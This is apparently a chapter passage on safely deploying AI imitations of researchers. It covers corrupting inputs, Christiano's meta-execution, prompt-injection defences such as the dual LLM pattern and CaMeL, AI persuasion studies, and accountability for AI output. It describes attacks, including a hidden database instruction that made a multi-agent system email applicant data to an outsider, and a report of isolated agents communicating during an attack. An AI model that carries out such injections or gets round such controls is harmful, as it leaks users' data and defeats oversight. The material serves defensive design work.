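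A message or document with this effect is a corrupting input. It might be a threat, a clever but wrong argument, or a phrase that accidentally triggers a strange reaction. A researcher may never come across one that works on her. If she reads five papers a day, she reads about 50,000 in a 40-year career, but an imitation working fifty times faster reads that many in ten months. An input so rare that she would see it once in her career would reach the imitation about once a year, even if nobody sent it deliberately.

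### Why a careful person may still be vulnerable

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, thinks people probably behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of inputs. He compares human values to machine-learning systems such as image classifiers, which can do well on ordinary photographs but fail on unfamiliar ones or ones altered slightly to fool them. The human mind arose with little foresight, so he sees no reason to expect it to be free of such faults.

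Dai describes two ways AI systems could mislead someone with a moral question. A system that sincerely tries to help might produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. A hostile system could do the same on purpose, and its task is fairly easy because it can check whether the person now agrees. A system that protects the person has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how.

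In the discussion under Dai's post, another researcher thought the comparison was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is too strange for their intuitions. The researcher added that such reasoning has worked well far from the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai answered that intuition and reasoning often go wrong in the same direction, and that other people have exploited this in cults and conspiracy theories. He granted that reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. Those conditions are mostly missing for an imitation that has no colleagues and only a few hours before its next reset.

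Cutting a person off from everyone else would prevent others from manipulating her, but Dai thinks it would badly damage her moral development. It would also make an imitated researcher useless, since she needs other people's papers and data. The deployer therefore has to decide how much outside material the imitation can read.

### Splitting a question until no part can carry an attack

Christiano's proposal, security amplification, is the strictest version of this control. A group of copies answers a question by splitting it into parts, and no copy reads anything as complicated as the whole question. If the parts are simple enough, none of them can contain a corrupting input.

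He suggested doing this with a procedure called meta-execution. Suppose a researcher fails badly whenever she reads the words "not playing solitaire". When a sentence containing them arrives, no copy of her reads it. One copy learns only that there is a list of characters, and has others group them into words. Each word goes to a separate copy, which can answer questions about it. Further copies work out that the sentence denies something, that the thing denied is an activity, and so on. The group can then use the sentence although no member has read the phrase. An attacker would have to get the group itself to produce the phrase, and the copies can make that difficult by choosing their wording partly at random.

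To say when a part is simpler than the whole, Christiano needs a measure of complexity:

1. Imagine asking the researcher to make up queries at random, by any method that isn't malicious. Let μ(Q) be the probability that she comes up with query Q.
2. Define the complexity of Q as k(Q) = −log μ(Q). With logarithms to base 2, a query that she would produce once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits.
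3. Assume that half the time she uses one particular method: she makes up a larger query, imagines splitting it into N subqueries, and picks one of those at random.
4. Consider a subquery Q′ that would come up in answering any of the queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on. She arrives at Q′ through Qᵢ with probability μ(Qᵢ) × 1/2 × 1/N. She can also arrive at it by other methods, so μ(Q′) is greater than the sum of all the μ(Qᵢ), divided by 2N.
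5. Q′ is simpler than the original query Q if μ(Q′) is greater than μ(Q). By the previous step, that is certain as long as Q accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the sum.

With 16 subqueries, 2N is 32, so someone who sees only one subquery must have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original query. Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquery has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original. "When did this event happen?" does so easily, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu or thousands of other subjects.

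The group keeps splitting until the parts are too simple to split further. The method works if those final parts are simpler than the simplest attack on one person. Christiano hopes to then repeat the process with groups in place of individuals, making attacks harder to find each time. He does not think his definition of complexity is the right one, but he thinks a better one could play the same role.

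A group of copies may behave badly even if each copy behaves well. Christiano gives the example of splitting "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" Both questions look harmless, but answering them separately leads the group to pursue a guess about the user's values as far as possible, which no sensible person would do if she knew the whole task.

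### How many different inputs are safe

Christiano would feel fairly safe if a well-briefed, thoughtful researcher could receive only 10⁸ different queries. He would feel fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and does not know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear. These are guesses, but they show how severe the restriction would be. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, translated them into roughly 10 and 38 words of typical English. A scientific paper's abstract is often several times longer than 38 words.

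Christiano thinks people could test 100 million random queries. A person who writes one every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He suspects that testers who look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. A year's work by ten such testers would then find as many attacks as 20 million to two billion random queries.

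If 100 million random queries caused no failure, the deployer could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 100 million such queries would cause one. That is strong evidence about accidents but very weak evidence about messages that somebody has chosen. If there are 10³⁰ possible messages, all equally likely, a rate of three in 100 million means that up to 3 × 10²² of them could be attacks. An outsider needs only one, and can search for it privately if the imitation runs on a model that anyone can use.

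Limiting the number of possible inputs removes this advantage, because a deployer that allows only 100 million can try them all. It has to go through them in order, since 100 million random draws would miss about 37% of them. The imitation could answer them quickly, but judging the answers at 30 seconds each would take one person about 400 working years. A program would have to do most of the judging, and it might miss the subtle failures that matter most.

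### The skill that gets lost

Saunders distinguishes high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight by how much the person answering the questions can read. In the high-bandwidth version, that person has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the material as she likes. She uses her common sense, but one corrupted copy can corrupt the others through its messages. In the low-bandwidth version, she can read only inputs from a fixed, limited set and passes on everything else without looking at it.

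The low-bandwidth version loses much of what made the researcher worth copying. Wei Dai pointed out that people have implicit knowledge they can use only when they see a whole task. His example is translation. Someone who knows French well can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, but a group in which nobody sees the whole sentence has to work from explicit rules. Christiano accepts that the translation would get worse, and that after enough splitting the group might know no French and could only suggest looking up the words. An experienced researcher's sense that a graph looks wrong is probably knowledge of this kind.

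Saunders also notes that if there are only 100 million possible inputs, somebody could record the person's response to each one and replace her with the resulting lookup table. Anyone who doubts that copies of a table could do good research should therefore doubt that a low-bandwidth imitation could.

Christiano replies that a group might recover an ability in a different way. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagreed about what a picture showed. One debater might claim that it showed a cat because it had pointed ears, then defend that claim by describing the lines around an ear. If they still disagreed at the end, the judge could look at a single pixel. He believes the honest debater can win quite easily, which suggests that a group could classify a picture that no member had seen. But the group would reason quite differently from the person being imitated, and the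 deployer chose an imitation to get that person's way of reasoning.

Christiano later added a note that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible. Years later, a reader searched a forum where AI safety researchers discuss such ideas and found one passing mention of either term in the previous three years. A deployer cannot buy or build this control today. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows how little protection ordinary testing gives against a deliberately chosen message.

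### Approved sources and summaries

Milder limits let the imitation read whole documents. The simplest is a list of approved sources. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) describes a version for AI agents that use web browsers. Content with a trusted label goes straight to an agent that can use tools, and everything else goes to a second agent without tools. The second agent also inspects each new tool's description and later output, because a harmless-looking tool can return a malicious message.

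Any such list has the weakness of approving documents by their source. A respected journal's website may have a comments section, and a trusted code library accepts bug reports from anyone. The deployer should therefore approve individual documents where it can and save a copy of each, so that nobody can change the text after approval.

A list of approved sources can also corrupt the imitation's judgement by what it leaves out. If a company asks an imitated safety researcher to assess its system and approves only its own reports, the imitation may endorse a system that the real researcher would have rejected after reading one critic. Somebody who doesn't benefit from the answer, ideally the imitated person, should be able to add sources.

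Another option is to have a different system read the document and give the imitation a summary. Like rewriting handover notes, this removes most hidden codes, as well as most accidental triggers. A wrong but persuasive argument can survive, because an accurate summary would include it. The summary may also omit a detail that would have made the researcher suspicious, such as an odd sample size in a footnote.

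### Separating instructions from data

Most recent work on unsafe inputs concerns prompt injection, where a language model follows an instruction that an outsider hid in a document. The usual structural defence is the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how it works. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. When a task involves such text, the privileged model calls a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools. Its answer goes into a labelled container that the privileged model can move but can't open.

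An injected instruction can still change what is in the container. If the quarantined model extracts an email address from a document, an attacker may be able to substitute another. A system called CaMeL addresses this by recording where each value came from. A trusted program carries out the privileged model's plan, attaches this record to every value, and checks the record against the deployer's rules before using a tool (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A rule might forbid sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted document. However, *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences, which filter the text or add warnings to the prompt.

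In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), the quarantined model may send the privileged model numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. For example, a shopping agent never reads customer reviews. The quarantined model gives each review a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and another for relevance, and the agent uses the median scores.

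| Task | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Performance on the first two tasks did not drop, because the agent needs only a few scores or a list of meeting times. The bug-fixing agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. It received the bug's category and the location of the suspicious lines, but not the user's description of what had gone wrong. Research is much more like bug fixing than like the other two tasks.

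These messages also fall far short of Christiano's standard. In a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, the bug-fixing design allows about four billion descriptions of a single suspicious region. With three regions, plus the bug's category and difficulty, there are about 10³¹ possible messages. The protection relies on the difficulty of writing an instruction in line numbers, not on there being few possible messages. The numbers can still be false, and Jacob and colleagues say their design does not prevent manipulation through misinformation. An attacker who can't tell the shopping agent to avoid a product could still post fifty bad reviews of it.

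### When protected agents work together

Protecting each agent may not protect the group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The user wanted a summary of the applicants sent to a colleague, but the database contained a hidden instruction to send the information to an outside address.

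The first two agents treated the database text as data and did not obey it. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed the applicants' information to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

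In the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the separate channels. A deliberate attack got through the gap, although the 0.2% figure alone would suggest that the gap hardly mattered. The separate channels made the system less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models. The same gap could open wherever one imitation writes a request for another. Handover notes cross a similar boundary, so a new copy should also receive them as data.

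Dongol (2026) argues in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that results like these cannot show that no attack would succeed, and cites work in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them. Dongol instead uses a proof-checking program to find out which designs are secure under stated assumptions. An agent counts as secure if a hidden instruction lets an attacker learn nothing they couldn't have learned from an agent that ignored such instructions.

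If an agent loses its ability to send messages before it reads the first untrusted document, it can't leak anything in a message. If it loses that ability only after reading, it can obey the document until then. A person who approves a reply should approve its exact text. If the approval instead permits the agent to send one message of any content, an injected instruction can use that permission to send private data in place of the approved reply.

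Dongol's proofs cover only agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, whereas a researcher often chooses her next step based on what she has just read. A deployer can get closer to the conditions the proofs cover by ending the episode after the reading, having a human approve a new plan, and giving that plan to a fresh copy of the imitation to carry out.

### Keeping the imitation's judgement sound

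Separation mainly controls what a system does after reading, so it gives less protection to an imitation of a researcher, whose main output is its judgement of what it reads. Dongol notes that when a quarantined model does all the reading, an injection can only corrupt its answer. A wrong answer from a scheduling agent may mean a missed meeting, but when an imitation decides whether an experiment was sound, a wrong answer is the failure the deployer most wants to avoid.

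The deployer also has to choose which of the two roles to give the imitation. As the privileged model, it would be safe from hidden instructions but would never read the research it was meant to judge. It makes more sense to use it as the quarantined model, which can read freely and recommend one action from a fixed list for ordinary software to carry out. A corrupting input could then change the recommendation but not make the imitation send anything or alter any files. The checks on finished work can catch some of the bad recommendations.

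Before other copies read a doubtful document, the deployer can test it on one disposable copy, using the same two-copy comparison as for handover notes. This should expose a document that changes the imitation's general attitudes, but it would miss one that changes only a single judgment, such as whether a particular drug is safe.

### Contact with people who want a particular answer

An interested party has a stake in what the imitation concludes. It might be the manufacturer of a drug, a researcher whose paper is disputed or another AI system that the imitation is evaluating. Human institutions often limit contact between interested parties and the people judging their case. Courts, for example, stop one side from speaking to the judge without the other present. An imitation may need this protection more than a person does, because interested parties can now use AI to argue their case.

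*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three studies, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

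Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and study what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the AI had to write messages about as short as the debaters' and at about the same speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

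The likely reason is the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across all groups the number of claims closely tracked persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

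In a fourth study, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

None of this work tested researchers or imitations of them, and a specialist judging work in her own field may be harder to persuade than a member of the public discussing policy. But knowing more about the issue reduced the AI's advantage over human persuaders only slightly, from 7.0 points to 5.4. A faithful imitation should be about as easy to persuade as the person it imitates, and it may face far more attempts.

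These results suggest that interested parties should send written statements to a person or a separate program, and never chat with the imitation. The deployer should limit the length of each statement and the number of claims in it, and someone should check the claims before the imitation reads them. A limit may only reduce the problem, since even the restricted AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters. If a conversation is unavoidable, a fresh copy that receives the checked claims but not the transcript should make the decision, because persuasion is strongest immediately after the conversation.

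Copies can also come into contact by routes nobody intended. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents communicated with one another during an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. A deployer can test isolation by putting a made-up word in one copy's documents and searching the other copies' work for it.

### Input limits judged against the six functions

Input limits partly replace deterrence. Fear of exposure may stop a human researcher from giving in to a bribe or a threat, and input limits can prevent an imitation from receiving either. They do not address temptations that arise in the work itself, such as skipping a control because the experiment is late.

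Restricting what the imitation can read helps selection by making test results more relevant. If the imitation will read only clinical trial reports in a standard form, the deployer can learn much more about it from 1,000 test reports than about an imitation that reads anything on the internet.

Restricting what the imitation can read makes its conclusions easier to explain in one respect, because the deployer can list every document it read before reaching them. No human expert could provide such a list. Splitting the work among many copies makes conclusions harder to explain. With five rounds of splitting each task into 16 parts, about a million copies would each have seen one fragment, and none could explain the result.

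A record of blocked messages can reveal that somebody is trying to influence the imitation, but restricting what it reads can also make its errors harder to detect. Researchers often discover errors by chance, when they read something outside their subject that contradicts what they believed. A narrow reading list makes this less likely, so other people or systems with wider access should look for contradicting evidence.

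The reading list also lets the deployer withdraw a document that turns out to be fraudulent or malicious and reopen every decision made by a copy that had read it. Input limits provide no redress, but a record of who approved each source gives an injured party a place to start seeking it.

Limits on what the imitation can read count as a compensating control only if they go beyond the spam filters and access rules that any organisation would have. A quarantined reader or a ban on private contact can qualify. The deployer should measure how well these limits withstand new attacks by people who know how the defence works. The attacks should include persuasive false arguments as well as hidden instructions.

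## Deciding what the imitation may be used for and who answers for it

A deployer that uses all four controls still has to decide what work to give its imitations and who will answer for it. Both decisions depend on how well the controls work together, because a control that is effective alone can weaken another.

### How the controls interfere with each other

Resets can hide a pattern that takes months to appear. Suppose a sound imitation of a chemist excludes an awkward measurement in 3% of its analyses, and a faulty one does so in 6%. In an episode with 20 analyses, either will usually exclude at most one measurement, so a reviewer who judges each episode separately can't tell them apart. Over 1,000 analyses the counts would be about 30 and 60, a difference far too large to be chance. Somebody therefore has to track such habits across episodes.

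Voting can hide a faulty member of an ensemble. Suppose one of three members has a fault in its saved state and always backs a bad answer, while the other two each back it 1% of the time. The two sound members outvote the faulty one about 98% of the time, so the results look fine. But the ensemble fails whenever either of them also backs the bad answer, which happens about 2% of the time, twice the failure rate of a single sound imitation. The deployer should log every member's answer as well as the result, and investigate any member that is repeatedly outvoted.

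An ensemble also gives an attacker more targets. If a document has a 0.5% chance of corrupting any one member, and the members' weaknesses are unrelated, it has a 1.5% chance of corrupting at least one of three. This does little harm if the members vote without conferring, because the document will corrupt two of them less than 0.01% of the time. If they confer first, a corrupted member can repeat the document's argument to the others. If members can send email or change files, a corrupted one can do damage before anyone votes. Members should therefore record their answers before any discussion, and only the ensemble's final answer should lead to action.

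Limits on what an imitation can read make it harder to question. A reviewer might ask why it relied on a certain clinical trial. If a quarantined model reduced the trial to a score of 7 out of 10, the imitation has no information about how the trial handled patients who dropped out. The reviewer's question is also a new input, and may quote a document that the limits were meant to keep out. One solution is to restart an archived copy, give it the question and the full document, and delete it afterwards so that nothing it read reaches the working copies. Its answer will partly be a new judgement rather than an account of the old one, but the reviewer will learn whether the missing details would have changed the result.

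### Which failures the controls have in common

Dung and Mai (2025) studied a similar problem among AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They start from defence in depth, which means using several protections so that the system stays safe if one fails. Like voting, this works much less well when the protections fail under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai chose seven methods and seven conditions that might defeat them, such as AI systems colluding, or work being no easier to judge than to do. They argued from the existing literature about whether each condition would defeat each method. In their table, the same five conditions defeat all three methods that are easy to add to current training, which train a model on ratings from people, on ratings from other AI systems, or on the answers of a weaker supervisor. A better combination is debate, in which two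 AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. Only one condition defeats both: a model generalising from its safety training in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai reached these results by reasoning, without experiments, and call them exploratory. They give no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from the results. Their table and text also disagree in places. For example, the table lists no weakness to deception or collusion for iterated amplification, in which a person splits a task among weaker AI systems, but they warn of both in the text. They also leave out monitoring and governance, which cover much of what a deployer of imitations would do.

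A deployer can still borrow the method. The table below applies it to the four controls, and it depends just as much on judgement.

| Condition | Do resets help? | Do votes help? | Do checks help? | Do reading limits help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member drifts during an episode | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| The members share a fault in their base model | No | No | If the checkers don't use that model | No |
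| An approved source is false | No | No | If the checkers read other sources | No |
| The whole profession makes the same mistake | No | No | If some checkers come from outside it | No |
| The deployer is in a hurry | No | No | No | No |

Haste corresponds to what Dung and Mai call unwillingness to pay a safety tax, meaning whatever must be given up to make a system safe. A manager with a deadline can lengthen the episodes, drop a member, skip the checks and widen the reading list on the same day, so no single person should be able to approve all four changes.

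When imitations share a fault, such as reliance on a false source or a profession-wide mistake, only checking helps, and only if the checkers don't share the fault. Checkers with the same training as the imitated people may miss it, so a deployer that hires them may wrongly count their checking as a control.

### A deployment with 10,000 outputs

Suppose three imitations of researchers answer the same 10,000 questions in a year, and 1% of each one's answers would be flawed without controls. A deployer that used only one imitation would get 100 flawed answers. If the three share one fifth of their flaws, a majority vote leaves about 22 flawed answers. Twenty are shared flaws, and about two come from questions on which two imitations happened to fail separately.

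A check that caught 80% of all flaws would leave about four flawed answers. But the checkers may share the blind spots of the people being imitated. If the check catches only 30% of the flaws in those blind spots and 80% of the others, about 14 flawed answers remain.

The deployer could easily miss this. If it tests the checkers on flaws from a single imitation, one fifth of those flaws are of the shared kind and the checkers catch 70% overall, so the deployer would expect about seven flawed answers to remain. But voting has already removed most of the flaws the checkers are good at finding, and they catch only 34% of the flaws left after the vote.

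Some improvements help much more than others:

| Change | Flawed answers that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4 |
| Two more imitated people join the vote | 14.0 |
| A second checker, as good as the first, works independently | 9.9 |
| The checker catches 60% of shared flaws instead of 30% | 8.4 |
| The members share a tenth of their flaws instead of a fifth | 7.5 |

The deployer should therefore spend its money on different base models or on checkers from another discipline before it adds more members.

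Resets and reading limits act before the vote. If 10 of the 20 shared flaws came from misleading documents and the reading limits blocked five of them, 15 shared flaws would reach the checkers and about 11 flawed answers would remain in total. Resets mainly remove drift, which is more likely to affect one member at a time, so in this example they would do more to prevent the two coincidences than to prevent the 20 shared flaws.

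### Measuring the rates

All of these numbers are assumptions until the deployer measures them. If reviewers find five flaws in a random sample of 500 outputs from one imitation, the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 2.3%. That range is wide, and the reviewers will have missed some flaws. The test with planted problems described earlier measures the share of flaws that members have in common.

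The checkers' catch rate has to be measured on planted flaws that the vote missed. If the vote misses 16% of planted flaws, the deployer needs to plant about 600 to get 100 that the vote misses. If the checkers then catch 30 of the 100, their true rate is probably between 21% and 40%, so between 12 and 16 flawed answers would remain in the deployment above.

Flaws are too rare in the finished outputs for the deployer to rely on examining those alone, though that would be simpler. With 14 flawed answers in 10,000, a random sample of 500 has about an even chance of containing none, and the deployer would have to read about 2,100 for a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample of 500 with no flaws is good evidence that nothing has gone badly wrong, but it does little to confirm the estimate of 14. The deployer should also record every flaw that users report later. If users report 25 in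 a year, the estimate was too low, even if the tests supported it.

### Permission by type of work

Fourteen flawed answers a year may be acceptable if each wastes only an afternoon, but not if one leads a company to release a dangerous product. The deployer should therefore grant permission separately for each type of work, based on whether anyone can check the work and whether anyone can undo its effects.

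An imitation of a toxicologist might write a program that converts units, which another program can test. It might also analyse how a chemical affects fish at different doses, and a second toxicologist can repeat that analysis from the raw data. But if it advises on whether a factory may resume discharging waste into a river, nobody can test the advice in time, and wrong advice could irreversibly poison the fish population.

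| Permission | What the imitation may do | Evidence needed first | Events that withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use after verification | Supply code, proofs and calculations that people use once a separate program has passed them | At least 300 varied planted flaws, none missed by the program | A serious flaw gets through, or the imitation gains access to the checking program |
| Use after reproduction | Run and write up studies that nobody relies on until a person has obtained the same result from the raw data | At most two failures in 100 reproduced results, and enough staff to keep reproducing them | Three or more failures in 100, a growing backlog, or somebody using a result too early |
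| Advice only | Offer arguments, objections and options to people who make the decision | Blind comparisons with the imitated person's own advice, and a record of every run | Contact with an interested party, a hidden rerun, or a decision that nobody can defend without citing the imitation |

If the imitation misses none of 300 planted flaws, the deployer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar flaws. But people can't count mistakes they don't recognise, so the imitation should only advise on irreversible decisions, however well it does in the comparisons.

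Some work falls between these types. If a choice can't be checked but is easy to reverse, such as which of two small projects to start, people can follow the imitation's advice on a small scale and see what happens. If a decision is irreversible but its basis can be checked, the deployer should require the check first and still leave the decision to a person. When a report mixes types of work, a decision based on it should follow the strictest permission that applies to any claim the decision relies on.

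A change to the base model, the standing instructions or the checker should suspend every permission until the deployer has repeated the tests. When a permission ends, the deployer has to recheck the work done since the last clean test. At 10,000 outputs a year, that is about 800 outputs with monthly tests and 200 with weekly tests.

Utah is trying a similar scheme with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. In the first phase, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, and reviewers score the risk of each disagreement between the system and the physician. Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before physicians can switch to reviewing renewals after the system issues them. Healthesystems reports that the first phase covers 250 patients and the second the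 next 1,000, but the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed by a random check of about 10%. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can't prescribe new medicines, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

The scheme starts with the strictest review, limits the system to routine decisions and makes promotion depend on results. Its weakness is the small number of cases. If physicians found no dangerous renewal among the first 250, Utah could be 95% confident only that fewer than 1.2% of renewals were dangerous. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 contained none. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that Doctronic's own data showed agreement with doctors in more than 99%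 of cases, but agreement on easy renewals is weak evidence about the rare dangerous one. A deployer that copies the scheme should choose the number of cases based on the failure rate it needs to rule out.

### Who can answer for the work

An imitation has no penalties to fear and no money to pay compensation, so deterrence and redress have to apply to people. Scientific publishing already holds people responsible for work they produce with AI. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added to its rules in January 2026, tells researchers not to list AI as an author and makes humans ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with it (ICMJE, 2026). It also requires them to disclose which tool they used and why.

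The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, had taken the same position earlier. COPE (2023) argues that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work and, not being a legal entity, can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. COPE holds human authors fully responsible for the parts that a tool produced. It has since given journals a way to enforce this through retraction. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that journals should retract a paper if there are serious concerns about who is accountable for the research, or if its authors concealed that AI was involved.

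Putting the imitated person's name on the imitation's paper comes close to fictitious authorship unless she has worked on the paper and agreed to answer for it. The system's training on her records doesn't count as her work on the paper. COPE also lists fictitious authorship as a reason for retraction.

The law is moving in a similar direction, though slowly. After the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* recounts that the argument failed. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) now rules out arguments of this kind in the state by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming that it caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according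 to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

The law doesn't make a deployer automatically liable. The deployer can argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault. After a bad vote by three imitations, the deployer could blame the developer of the base model, who could blame the deployer's instructions. An injured person may need years to find out who owes what. The deployer can avoid much of this delay by agreeing in advance to compensate the injured person before settling with its suppliers.

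US federal courts have a related problem with AI systems as experts. Judges test whether an expert witness used reliable methods, but it's unclear whether the same test applies to AI output presented without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted a rule that would apply the test to such output and ordinarily require a human expert to explain how the system works. The committee notes that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. It decided in May 2026 to study the rule further, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that the rule can't take effect for more than three years. Unlike a facial-recognition program, an imitation could answer a lawyer's questions, but its answers would come from the same system whose reliability is in dispute.

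The most practical rules come from surveyors, who value property and inspect buildings. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out a standard that has bound members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors since 9 March 2026. When an AI output materially affects a service, a qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise a written decision on whether the output is reliable enough to use. The decision lists the assumptions, each concern and the reason for it, and anything that could reduce it. The surveyor is named in the decision and accepts responsibility for using the output. Firms must also tell clients in advance when they will use AI, how to seek redress and, where the information is available, how far the firm's insurance covers it.

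A deployer of imitated researchers could divide responsibility in the same way. A named person answers for the decision to rely on a piece of work, and needs the authority to refuse it, access to the records and enough time to read them. The organisation answers for giving that person enough time and for any resulting harm, which requires money or insurance. The deployer should appoint the person before the work starts, because Lerner and Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to justify themselves.

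Someone other than the imitated researcher should sign for the imitation's work. She knows best whether the work resembles her own, but she also has the blind spots that produced its mistakes. She should still be able to object if the deployer uses her name to make the work look more reliable.

### Signing for more work than anyone can read

Someone who signs for the outputs may be accountable in name only if she doesn't have time to read them. At half an hour each, 10,000 outputs take 5,000 hours to read, roughly the working year of three people. A signer with 300 hours could read 6% of them. If a flawed output does harm, she will probably not have read it, and the organisation may have appointed her mainly to have someone to blame.

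The surveyors' standard addresses this objection through sampling. Pullinger and Rowlands accept that a firm using AI to produce many outputs generally need not examine each one. The firm must instead examine random samples at regular intervals, and it remains accountable for every output. The standard sets no sample size, so a firm could formally comply while reading very little.

Sampling is much better at revealing a general decline than at finding a particular flaw. Suppose the signer reads a random 600 of the 10,000 outputs and recognises half of the flawed ones she reads. Any given flawed output has a 3% chance of being caught. She would have a 35% chance of noticing at least one flawed output at the expected rate of 14 in 10,000, and a 95% chance if the controls broke down and 1% of outputs were flawed. Random sampling doesn't deter the imitation, but it does deter the people who run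 the system, because they can't know which outputs she will read.

A stricter reply is to limit volume to what signers can read. A signer who spends 20 hours a week reading can cover 40 outputs a week, or about 1,900 in a working year, so 10,000 outputs would take more than five signers. Each signature then means that the signer has read the output, as readers expect, but the deployer gives up much of the speed it wanted from the imitation. The limit makes most sense for conclusions that other work will depend on.

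Liability gives the deployer a reason to prevent harm even when nobody reads the output. Suppose a deployer's imitations give 14 flawed answers a year and each does $50,000 of damage. If the deployer pays for all the damage, it loses about $700,000 a year, and halving the share of flaws that its imitations have in common would save it about $345,000. If injured people can trace and prove only one case in ten, the same improvement saves about $35,000, and the deployer may not make it. Liability therefore works only if the deployer keeps records that outsiders can use against it and can afford to pay.

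It isn't always clear whether anyone will be liable. Drug Topics (2026) reports that Doctronic's own physician is the named prescriber on the renewals. Once physicians stop reviewing every case, that physician will not have seen many of them. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law professor Michelle Mello says that a doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems, but that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI system would be. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, which may matter more to an injured patient than who the named prescriber is.

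The objection is right about a person who signs 10,000 outputs as though she had read them. The signer should instead state what she did, such as "I read 40 of these 800 reports, chosen at random, and found no serious flaw." She then answers for the sample and for stopping the work if the sample is bad, while the organisation answers for all 800 reports. The deployer can also test whether signing makes a difference by planting seriously flawed outputs in the signer's queue and withdrawing them before anyone uses them. If she approves 18 of 20 flawed outputs, her signature adds almost nothing, however much time she has.

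Checking a sample of the imitation's outputs can't protect a single irreversible decision, and compensation can't undo harm such as the loss of a river's fish. The person who signs off on such a decision has to read everything relevant to it and be able to defend it with her own reasons. If nobody in the organisation has the time or knowledge to do that, the organisation should not use the imitation's advice for the decision.
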